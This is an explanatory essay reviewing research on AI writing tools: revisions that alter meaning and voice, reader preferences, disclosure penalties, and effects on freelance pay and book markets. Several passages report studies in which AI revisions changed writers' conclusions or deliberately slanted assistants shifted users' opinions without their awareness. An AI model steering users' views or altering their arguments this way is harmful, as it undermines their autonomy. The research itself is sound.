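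A small average shift in embeddings can still hide serious changes in meaning. Swapping the drawbacks and the benefits reverses an argument, but it probably barely changes the embedding because both versions are about the same subject. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this mainly with examples. Measuring how often it happens would require reading the revisions and checking each claim against the original.

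The students also never saw the AI revisions, so they had no chance to reject them. Reviews for a 2026 AI conference, in which researchers advise on which papers to accept, provide some evidence from real use. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, but detection software classed 21% of them as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one of each. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The AI reviews also listed clarity as a strength about a third less often, and reproducibility more than twice as often.

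The detector may have made mistakes, and reviewers who break the rules may be more lenient even without AI. Still, the reviews differed in their criteria as well as their wording. A reviewer who only wanted help with the prose may have left part of the verdict to the AI.

### Losing a voice while keeping the story

A personal story carries some of its meaning in how the writer tells it. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and a third was simply to rewrite it.

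The three models mostly preserved the stories' content. The average similarity between a story and its revision was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for two unrelated texts. But all three changed the style in the same direction. With the first prompt, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by two thirds. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. In a story about a breakup, "I'm absolutely broken" became "Even so, I am absolutely broken", which sounds calmer.

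The revisions also described fewer actions and perceptions as they happened. They added more hindsight, with phrases such as "looking back", and used fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns. In the essay about the father's garage, a model might replace the son's puzzlement at the jars with a reflection on what he later understood them to mean.

Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average size of the changes by about a third, from d = 1.11 to d = 0.76, which is still nearly a large effect. The request largely stopped the loss of contractions, but first-person pronouns still fell and hindsight still increased. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts are better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. Writers probably find removals harder to spot, because the new version doesn't show where something was removed.

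The average effect also varied by model. With the first prompt, it was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini. The study doesn't show how these changes compare with a human editor's, and human editors also add commas and tidy up slang. The people who told the stories didn't say whether they minded the changes. Some might have been pleased, but a writer who asks for better grammar hasn't asked for a change in how the narrator comes across.

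### When the writer's own opinion changes

A writer who finishes a draft before using AI can at least check the AI's revision against it. Suggestions that arrive during the writing can change what the writer thinks, so the writer may have nothing to check them against.

In an early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The slanted assistant affected what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

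Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe two experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As they typed, an AI assistant suggested biased ways to continue. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its influence.

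The researchers warned people before or after writing that the AI was biased, but Mor Naaman, one of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A notice under the text box saying that AI can be biased is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The researchers biased these assistants on purpose. They also surveyed people soon after the writing, so the results can't show whether the new opinions lasted. Most people in these experiments thought they were just getting help with typing. Nobody calls it a loss of control when a good newspaper column changes people's minds, but its readers usually know that the author is trying to persuade them. Ordinary chatbots can be biased unintentionally, as the essays on self-driving cars suggest, and Science News points out that one biased model could shift opinion across a whole population.

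*Reactive Writers* helps explain why people don't notice AI's influence on what they write. The study combined interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often built on the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, but they felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

Suppose a tenant is writing to a landlord about a broken boiler and hasn't decided whether to threaten to withhold rent. After the words "If you do not fix the boiler", the assistant suggests "I would be grateful for an update". The tenant accepts this and writes the rest of the letter in the same polite tone, approving every sentence. The letter doesn't contradict what the tenant meant to say, because the tenant hadn't yet decided whether to make the threat.

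This seriously challenges the view that final approval is enough to keep a person in charge. Writing a draft before using AI, or even a one-line note of what the text should say, would give the writer something to compare with the result. That seems likely to help, but these experiments didn't test it.

Writers who work with AI suggestions also have more to evaluate. Students may find this harder than professionals do, since they are still learning to tell a good argument from a weak one.

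### Does understanding the tool help?

If warnings don't work, explaining how the tool works might help. Pilots are safer when they understand their aircraft's systems, and *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding an AI writing tool helps writers too. In the study, 48 people with little experience of these tools wrote a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

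The people who got the fuller explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

The experiment was small, and the researchers' pilot study had the opposite result. Among the pilot's eight participants, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. The main result may not hold in a larger group, but it does not support the hope that people will check AI text carefully once they know how a language model works.

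### Questions that interrupt the writer

Another approach is to make people stop and think before they can continue, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Doctors use one when they have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for workplace writing, such as summarising a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft, along with a plan of the steps it would follow. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. For example, the AI might plan to group customers' complaints by topic and recommend fixing the most common one. That plan assumes the most common complaint matters most, but a fire reported by only three customers would be more serious than a minor fault reported by many.

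| Group | Before reviewing the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Looked for unstated assumptions in the plan | Reduced over-reliance the most, without extra mental effort |
| What-if | Considered what would happen if a key step changed | Less effective, though people found it more helpful |
| Both | Answered both kinds of question | No added benefit, and possibly some harm |
| Neither | Went straight to the draft | The comparison group |

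People preferred the questions that protected them less. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier research, where the most effective interruptions were often the most frustrating. A company that chooses features by asking users what they like could easily pick the less protective ones.

The participants were judging whether the AI's work was ready to use, so the experiment is mostly about catching a tool's mistakes. It doesn't show whether the questions would preserve a writer's voice or keep the writer's opinions from drifting. Looking for assumptions might help prevent that drift, since a slanted suggestion often depends on an assumption, but this would need testing.

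### Showing how much text came from the AI

Writers might keep more control if they could see how much of their text came from the AI. A program can estimate this by counting shared phrases. Suppose a chatbot suggests "I expect a reply by Friday" and a tenant writes "I would like a reply by Friday". The tenant's sentence contains five three-word phrases, from "I would like" to "reply by Friday". Two of them, "a reply by" and "reply by Friday", also appear in the suggestion, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

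A writer can use the same phrase as an AI by chance. To allow for this, Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, compared every text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and wrote two responses to it, at least one of them with AI help. This help was a complete answer for an analytical task, and a list of key points with a proposed structure for a creative task.

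People who saw the complete answer wrote texts more like it in wording and in how positive or negative they sounded. The suggestions were accurate and participants were free to ignore them, so the result shows influence but not necessarily harm. It also can't show that complete answers influence people more than outlines do, because the two kinds of help were given for different tasks.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that displays measures of overlap as a person writes. They tried it with four students, who thought aloud as they used it. The editor seemed to make the students more aware of what they had reused, but four people aren't enough to show that such a display changes what writers do.

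Even an accurate score for how many phrases a text shares with the AI's output could mislead. A writer who rewords every sentence but keeps the AI's argument would score low, while a tenant who gives the chatbot every fact and demand and gets back exactly the letter they wanted would score high. Welzel and Vincent therefore argue for measuring structure and sentiment as well as wording.

The timing of suggestions matters too. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,445 writing sessions in which people accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they asked for but still wrote 72.6% of the final text. A display of word counts would show that share as the writers' own, even if a suggestion in the second sentence had set the direction of the text and so influenced many of their words.

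### Tools that ask questions

Some designers try to avoid these problems by building tools that prompt writers with questions and leave the sentences to them. Bui and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary text suggestions by having 401 people write either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. One version of the assistant displayed a question when the writer paused for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The other suggested words after a pause of about one second. For example, it offered "thank you for always being there for me" to someone who had started a letter to "Baba".

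People who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own, but those who got suggestions rated the tool as easier to use and had a larger boost in mood. Within the suggestion group, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control. But people who cared less about the letter may have accepted more suggestions, so this doesn't show that accepting them caused the difference. Some people also didn't notice the questions.

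The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether questions leave people feeling as much ownership as writing alone does. Feeling in control also doesn't prove that a writer is in control. The people in *Reactive Writers* felt fully in charge while an assistant was steering them. Questions can steer writers too. For example, asking how a friendship influenced a hobby gives the writer a topic. In the creativity experiments, general advice from AI left people less original afterwards.

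Two newer tools base their questions closely on the writer's argument. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a program that waits until the writer asks for feedback, then maps the essay's claims and the reasons given for them. If a reason doesn't support its claim, a chatbot asks about it without giving the answer. Once the writer has stated the problem, the program adds a reminder beside the passage.

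Hugenroth and colleagues tested how well language models could do this analysis. On samples of 100, the model they chose matched human readers on 91.2% of the links between claims and reasons, and was right 87% of the time about whether one statement followed from another. The second test used pairs of short statements, which are probably easier than real essays. If the model did equally well on essays, about one in eight of those judgements would be wrong, and writers could waste time defending sound arguments or change them for no reason.

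Only seven people have tried the program, and four of them used the chatbot. One liked that it "let me think for myself", while another said it asked a question that the next few sentences of the essay already answered. The pilot didn't measure whether anyone's argument improved.

With the other tool, which Bi, Wei and Zhou (2026) describe in *Prober.ai*, a student picks one of two imaginary readers, a harsh expert who looks for gaps in the logic or a newcomer who gets lost in the jargon. The program asks questions from that reader's point of view and suggests a revision only after the student has written a defence.

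To stop students from typing "not sure" and moving on, the program checks that the defence has at least 18 words, includes a reasoning word such as "because", and relates to the question. A language model then judges whether it addresses the right point. After two failed attempts, a student who has made a real effort gets a hint anyway. A determined student could probably still pass these checks by having another chatbot write the defence. Bi and colleagues present the program as a prototype and give no evidence that students argue better after using it. The program records every question, defence and revision so that researchers can study this in classrooms.

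## Does good writing still need a human contribution?

Tools that ask writers questions slow them down to keep them in charge of the text. The extra work is easier to justify if it also improves the writing, and many people who favour AI as a supplement assume it does. They reason that a model is fast and fluent and a person has judgement, so the two together should write better than either could alone.

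### Three results to compare

To test whether human involvement still improves writing, researchers need to compare people writing alone, AI writing alone and the two working together. Most writing experiments leave out AI alone, so they can show whether AI helps people write better, but not whether a person's involvement improves on what AI would write by itself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an example in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with a program's advice, but the program alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, the program alone also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

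Only the bird task shows what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They suggest that people who are better than the program at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses it for a gain over people working alone, and reports that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher on a set of problems when they had AI.

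### What the averages show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were stronger than AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when AI was stronger, the combination did worse than AI alone (g = −0.54).

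Writing might be an exception. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). However, there were only 34 such results, and they are also consistent with no advantage over the better one alone.

Few of those experiments used language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that covers only generative AI, and it used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had processed 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is much less certain than the first because fewer than a tenth of the results included AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers themselves at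 each stage.

The update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as reporters and AI do in the Cleveland newsroom. This is only a correlation, and the average covers very different kinds of work, so it doesn't establish whether dividing the task improves writing.

*Generative AI and Creativity*, the 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel that found a large loss of variety in creative tasks, gives separate figures for creative writing. AI alone did much worse than people alone (g = −0.72). People with AI did about as well as people without it (g = 0.05, with a plausible range from −0.41 to 0.51), even though the studies included Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which AI ideas improved individual stories. On these figures, stories clearly needed a person and gained little from AI. But most of the studies tested GPT-4 or older models,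 and current models write far better.

### An experiment in Venice

For *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice that looked more closely at how people use AI. They asked 360 people, mostly students, to write about 150 words in Italian on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT however they liked. Four outside readers, who didn't know about the AI, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

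Access to ChatGPT raised the average score by about 0.3 points, a small effect. People who had access but never used it did no better than the comparison group. Among users, scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight and then fell. Someone who sent eight requests scored roughly a point higher than someone who sent none.

Atzori and colleagues think this pattern reflects people exploring and refining ideas, since copying an answer takes only one request. That would support using AI to supplement writers. But people chose how often to use ChatGPT, and those who sent eight requests may have cared more about the task. The average was about three requests, so the drop after eight is based on a few heavy users.

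Another result points the other way. Texts scored higher when they shared more of their wording with ChatGPT's replies, and beyond that overlap, asking for ideas made little difference. If readers liked ChatGPT's wording, its unedited answer might have scored just as well, but the experiment didn't include texts written by ChatGPT alone. Noy and Zhang did include such texts in their study of workplace writing, and they scored as well as the texts people had submitted.

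### Expert writers against AI

It is easier for AI to outperform students on a 150-word exercise than to outperform professional writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. The writers and three language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. All worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen.

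Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate test, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. They split each author's books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happened in each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the author's prose. They left out the passages the writers had been asked to imitate.

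Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which convert to roughly these percentages:

| Readers | Question | Chose AI that had only instructions | Chose AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General public | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
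| General public | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The first round gave some support to the view that AI should supplement human writers, because experts strongly preferred passages by people. That support disappeared in the second round, when even experts slightly preferred the AI's writing, though the models dated from 2024. This seems to be partly because the extra training got rid of habits such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the AI passages in the first round and only 3% in the second.

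Members of the public hardly agreed about which passages were better written, so their preference for AI averages very different tastes. The contest was also unusual. Imitating Han Kang is a good test of skill, but most novelists try to sound like themselves, and some of the 28 writers might have won with a passage in their own voice.

Two other comparisons favoured AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. FlowingData (2026) points out that the passages were short and isolated, so the quiz couldn't test whether AI can keep a longer piece coherent. *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 新京报, describes an experiment at Villanova University in the US in which 1,682 readers judged three stories by people and three AI versions of them. They found the AI stories more engaging, although they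 valued a story more if they thought a person had written it, as CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports. They also couldn't tell which stories were AI-generated, according to Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

In all three comparisons, the AI started from human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models got a detailed account of a scene that an acclaimed author had already imagined. The Villanova stories were versions of stories by people. For the quiz, an AI picked a strong piece of existing writing and wrote its own version, as the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) notes. These results show that AI can match or beat people at writing the sentences once someone has supplied the material, but not that it can find something worth writing about.

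### Flat plots and muted feelings

More detailed comparisons of AI and human fiction show weaknesses that might not be visible in a short passage. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off about 3,000 *New Yorker* stories and 330 stories by less established writers partway through, then had four versions of the same language model finish them. One version had only been pre-trained, and the others had also been through successive stages of post-training.

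They used embeddings to measure how much the subject changes from each sentence to the next. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump. In the essay about the father's garage, for example, the son might spend a paragraph on the jars and then turn abruptly to the funeral. Compared with the original *New Yorker* endings, these shifts were 8% less uneven in the version without post-training and 22% less uneven in the final version.

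The final version also wrote fewer sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity and more that were neutral. Its style hardly changed with the kind of story it was continuing, and the differences in style between the three collections shrank by more than 90%. The loss was greatest for the *New Yorker* stories, which had the most emotion and the most distinctive style to begin with. Li and colleagues also cite Russell and others, who found that AI stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots with a single line of action.

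More variation isn't always better, though. The amateur stories on one free website shifted subject slightly more unevenly than the *New Yorker* stories did, and few editors would call them better written. Li and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model, and simply told it to continue the story. A leading model would probably produce an abrupt change of scene if a writer asked for it.

These findings can be consistent with readers' preference for AI. A 450-word passage whose events are already decided leaves little room for an overly tidy plot. Readers may enjoy smooth passages but tire of a whole novel written that way, though no one in these experiments read a novel. Flat writing may also partly reflect what people want, since Li and colleagues cite evidence that the people who grade answers for post-training tend to prefer familiar text.

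Most of the flattening came from post-training, so it probably isn't a permanent limit of language models. Chakrabarty and colleagues removed many of GPT-4o's clichés with a modest amount of extra training. The argument that fiction needs people because AI stories are flat therefore depends on a fault that developers may be able to fix.

### What happens when readers know

In blind comparisons, readers judge only the text, but people who buy a book usually know, or think they know, who wrote it. To study how this affects readers' judgments, researchers give everyone the same text and change only the stated author.

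In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated writing by ChatGPT 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, mainly because they seemed to find it less authentic. The researchers tried to reduce the effect, for example by making the AI seem more human or describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably worked. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports that readers also respond less favorably to stories written by people if they carry an AI label.

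Readers may mark writers down for admitting that they used AI as a supplement, though the penalty may be smaller if the AI did less. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that ratings of essays and stories fell most when people learned that AI had generated some of the content.

The effect is small enough for a single experiment to miss. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story by Claude. Those who thought a person had written it rated it 4.72 out of 7, while those who knew it was by AI rated it 4.52. The gap of about 4% is close to the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments, but with so few people it could be due to chance. The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story took to write, with typical guesses of about two and a half hours for a person and six minutes for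 the AI. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more.

Lower ratings may not change what people buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half thought Brown had written it, and the researchers told the rest that ChatGPT had. The second group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But both groups offered almost exactly the same amounts when they could give up part of a 50-cent bonus, or do a few minutes of typing, to read the ending.

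In that experiment, 37% of people said they would pay more for a story by a person, yet the label made no clear difference to what even this group offered. So the 72% of Britons who told YouGov they would be less likely to read a partly AI-generated article may not all act on it. But Abel and Johnson's readers were already halfway through the story and probably wanted to know how it ended. An AI label might still put people off a novel in a shop, which they haven't started reading.

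### Is the lower rating a mistake?

Some of the AI label's effect looks like a mistake by readers. Abel and Johnson's readers found a story more predictable when they thought AI had written it, although the text was the same. A critic who praises a plot, then calls it mechanical after learning that AI was involved, is probably making the same mistake.

Finding a text less authentic is different, because authenticity depends partly on where the text came from. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI art, lists three things that research suggests people value besides the work itself: the effort behind it, its connection to its maker, and the experience of a human mind. Suppose a reader is moved by the son's remark that he had no idea what most of the jars were for, then learns that a model invented both the son and the garage. She has a good reason to value the essay less, even though the words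 are the same, because she thought she was reading about a real man's grief.

This weakens Hart's argument that only the words on the page should matter. If readers value a text partly for its origin, a blind test misses some of what they want, even if it measures the writing well. The label experiments, however, don't measure writing quality. Raj told PsyPost that his team's study "does not speak to the quality" of AI writing, because everyone read the same text.

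Whether a person wrote the text matters much less for a refund policy, because readers don't care about the writer's feelings. It may also matter less for a thriller than for a memoir, although Hart's critics show that some fiction readers care a great deal.

### Two claims that need different evidence

People who say that good writing needs a human often combine the claim that a person's input improves the text with the claim that human authorship matters however good the text is.

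The first claim depends on how good the models are, so better models may overturn it. It already looks weak for routine workplace writing, and it no longer holds for every short literary passage. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people tended to make results worse when the AI was better than they were at the task. If the same is true of writing, human editors will be able to improve fewer texts as models get better. Someone who supports the supplement view only for the sake of quality should then be willing to let AI write the other texts alone.

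Polishing a model's prose may soon add nothing, but someone will still have to supply the facts and memories that the model doesn't have, such as the jars in the garage. The experiments could barely detect this contribution because they either gave the AI everything it needed or set a question that anyone could answer.

Better models can't refute the second claim, because it isn't about the quality of the text. The man who wants to find his own words for his father has the same reason to write however well the chatbot writes. But the number of readers who care could change. Raj and colleagues finished collecting data in mid-2024, and people may mind AI less as they get used to it, or more as they see more of it.

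The second claim also supports less than people sometimes want. It doesn't show that human writing is better, and it gives no reason to keep a person writing texts whose origin nobody cares about. Abel and Johnson compare human writing to handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones even when they work no better. But buyers pay extra only if they trust that the goods are handmade, and readers who can't tell an AI story from a human one have to rely on the author or publisher to tell them.

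## What happens to writers' pay, and which rules require a human author

Even if readers go on valuing human writing, writers can lose income when each text takes less time. Suppose a freelance writer charges $50 an hour and takes 10 hours over an article, so a client pays $500. With a chatbot's help, the article takes 4 hours and costs $200. A client who ordered 10 articles a month was paying for 100 hours of work. To keep the writer busy for 100 hours, the client now has to order 25:

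orders × hours per article = total hours

before: 10 × 10 = 100

after: 25 × 4 = 100

To keep the writer's hours the same, the client has to order 2.5 times as much writing, and so still spends $5,000 a month. At a fixed hourly rate, writers keep their hours only if clients spend everything they save on more writing. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people with access to ChatGPT took about 16 minutes per task instead of 27, so they would need about 1.7 times as many tasks to fill the same day.

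Orders might rise that much. A small shop that couldn't afford a $500 article may buy one for $200. But the shop needs only so many articles, and its customers have limited time to read them. The owner can also use the chatbot, and may stop hiring writers if it takes only an hour to produce a usable article. Word processors also made writers faster, but clients still needed someone to write the articles.

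Refusing to use AI doesn't protect a writer from falling pay. If the going price for an article falls to $200 and it still takes 10 hours to write, the writer earns $20 an hour. Writers who use AI can undercut each other, which pushes the price down further. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is about Bangladeshi freelancers in this position. Many more people want this work than there are jobs, and the clients, who are in richer countries, can easily find someone else, so the freelancers have little power to hold out for the old price.

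### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Demand on freelance platforms changes quickly when a new tool appears because clients buy one job at a time and don't have to lay anyone off. The platforms' records are also better evidence than writers' own reports of lost work. Economists can compare demand for work that AI does well with demand for work it does badly. If both fall equally, the cause is probably something other than AI, such as a weak economy.

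Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. After ChatGPT's release, those in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, according to *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026). Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so the average job probably paid less. A record of good work did not protect freelancers, and Hui and colleagues found some signs that top freelancers lost most. One possible reason is that ChatGPT narrows the gap between strong and weak writers, so clients have less reason to pay extra for the best.

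Demirci and colleagues (2025) counted clients' job posts on a leading platform and found a much larger fall. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. For writing alone, the fall was 30%, according to *AI and jobs*.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Many job posts never lead to a contract, and a freelancer who loses blog-writing work can bid for other jobs, so the number of jobs each freelancer wins may fall much less than the number of posts. The 21% figure is also relative to more manual work, so it would exaggerate the loss of writing work if clients saved money on writing and spent it on that manual work.

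*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found the steepest declines in short-term work of the kinds AI can replace, including writing and translation. A client can probably describe a short job fully in a prompt, whereas a long one depends more on knowing the business. Another study in *AI and jobs* found that the number of active freelancers in writing and translation also fell, but more slowly than the number of jobs, so those who stayed faced more competition.

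All of these studies cover the period soon after ChatGPT appeared. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) shows that the decline in freelance writing work continued. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Over the next year, their share of all posts dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3%. Content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations that excluded schoolwork.

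The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers. The researchers don't claim to show that ChatGPT caused the fall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern in which work that people often do with ChatGPT loses ground on Upwork and other work gains.

Chin and colleagues also looked at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving what AI has produced. The fixed budgets in these posts were about 52% higher than in other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. But AI-generated written content was one of the tasks whose share of these posts fell between 2023 and 2025, so the higher budgets are a weak reason to advise writers to offer AI-assisted writing. Clients increasingly wanted finished videos, marketing campaigns and AI features built into their software. Those need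 skills many writers don't have, and a client who only wants AI text can generate it.

Falling pay could also make it harder for freelancers to learn new skills. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that gig workers face a "compounding" loss of skill. As their work loses value, they use AI to finish jobs faster and have less time for deep learning, so they can offer less that a client couldn't get from AI. They also have no employer who might give them training or a slower project. The paper presents this loss of skill as a risk, and no one has yet run the long trials of unassisted writing that could test it.

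### More than twice as many new books

AI has increased the supply of books. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In some categories they rose tenfold.

Readers could gain from this even if the average new book got worse. Suppose 1,000 books come out each month and 10% of them are worth reading. If AI triples the number to 3,000 but only 5% are worth reading, readers have 150 good books to choose from instead of 100. If only 2% are worth reading, they have 60.

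Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, tried to find out which of these is happening. They had no sales figures, so they estimated readership from the number of people who had rated each book, adjusting for the extra time older books have had to collect ratings. The average book released in the AI period had fewer readers and lower star ratings, but so many more books came out that the number with a modest readership grew. The January 2026 version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the top 100 books in each category each month were no better than before, but the next thousand were better.

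The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk as the study has developed. The January version estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. Another version put the gain at 7% in 2025, and the latest describes it only as modest. The first two estimates could both be right, because one is a long-run projection and the other covers a single year, but the 7% estimate is better evidence of what readers have gained so far.

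More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, and those books had fewer readers than the rest. Most of the difference arose because people who publish with AI tend to be authors whose books would attract fewer readers anyway, so the figures don't show that a good novelist who uses AI will lose readers.

Authors who were publishing before language models arrived now release more books, including about as many written without AI as before. That benefits readers who like those authors, but Reimers and Waldfogel measured books and readers, not income. If readers kept buying 1.2 million copies of new e-books a month as releases rose from 120,000 to 300,000, average sales would fall from 10 copies a title to 4. An established author would probably lose less than that, since most of the new books have few readers.

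The growth is also concentrated on Amazon. US copyright registrations for books and similar works barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and new ISBNs, the codes publishers use to identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Authors who self-publish e-books in popular genres therefore probably face the most new competition.

### When anyone can send a good letter

Good writing has also helped people get other kinds of paid work, because employers treat it as a sign of effort or ability. A freelancer who describes the client's problem in detail has evidently read the advert and wants the job. Economists call this a signal, and it works only if it takes enough effort to deter people who don't care about the job.

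Suppose 50 people apply for a job and 10 of them are serious. Before AI, most of the serious applicants write a letter tailored to the job and most of the others paste in a standard one. Then a tool appears that tailors a letter with one click.

| | Serious applicants who send a tailored letter | Others who send one | Share of tailored letters from serious applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 8 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% |
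| After the tool | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

An employer who picks an applicant at random has a 20% chance of finding a serious one, so the employer now learns very little from a tailored letter. Employers are worse informed than before, even though every letter may be better.

This happened on Freelancer.com, another large platform. In April 2023 it gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs, which drew about 51 applications each. They measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job advert, using cosine similarity and giving more weight to rarer words.

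Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large effect. People whose earlier letters had been generic gained most from access to it, so letters became harder to tell apart. Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation better tailored was associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job. After it arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (when an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

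Applicants who wrote their own letters lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for letters written without the platform's tool, and by 70% for letters written with it. Freelancers gained less from writing a careful letter because employers could no longer rely on letters as evidence of effort. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than new ones, perhaps because they remembered what applications used to look like.

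Employers began to rely more on applicants' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs and reviews and are harder to fake than a letter. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. This favours people who already have a record and makes it harder for a newcomer with no reviews to win a first job with an excellent letter.

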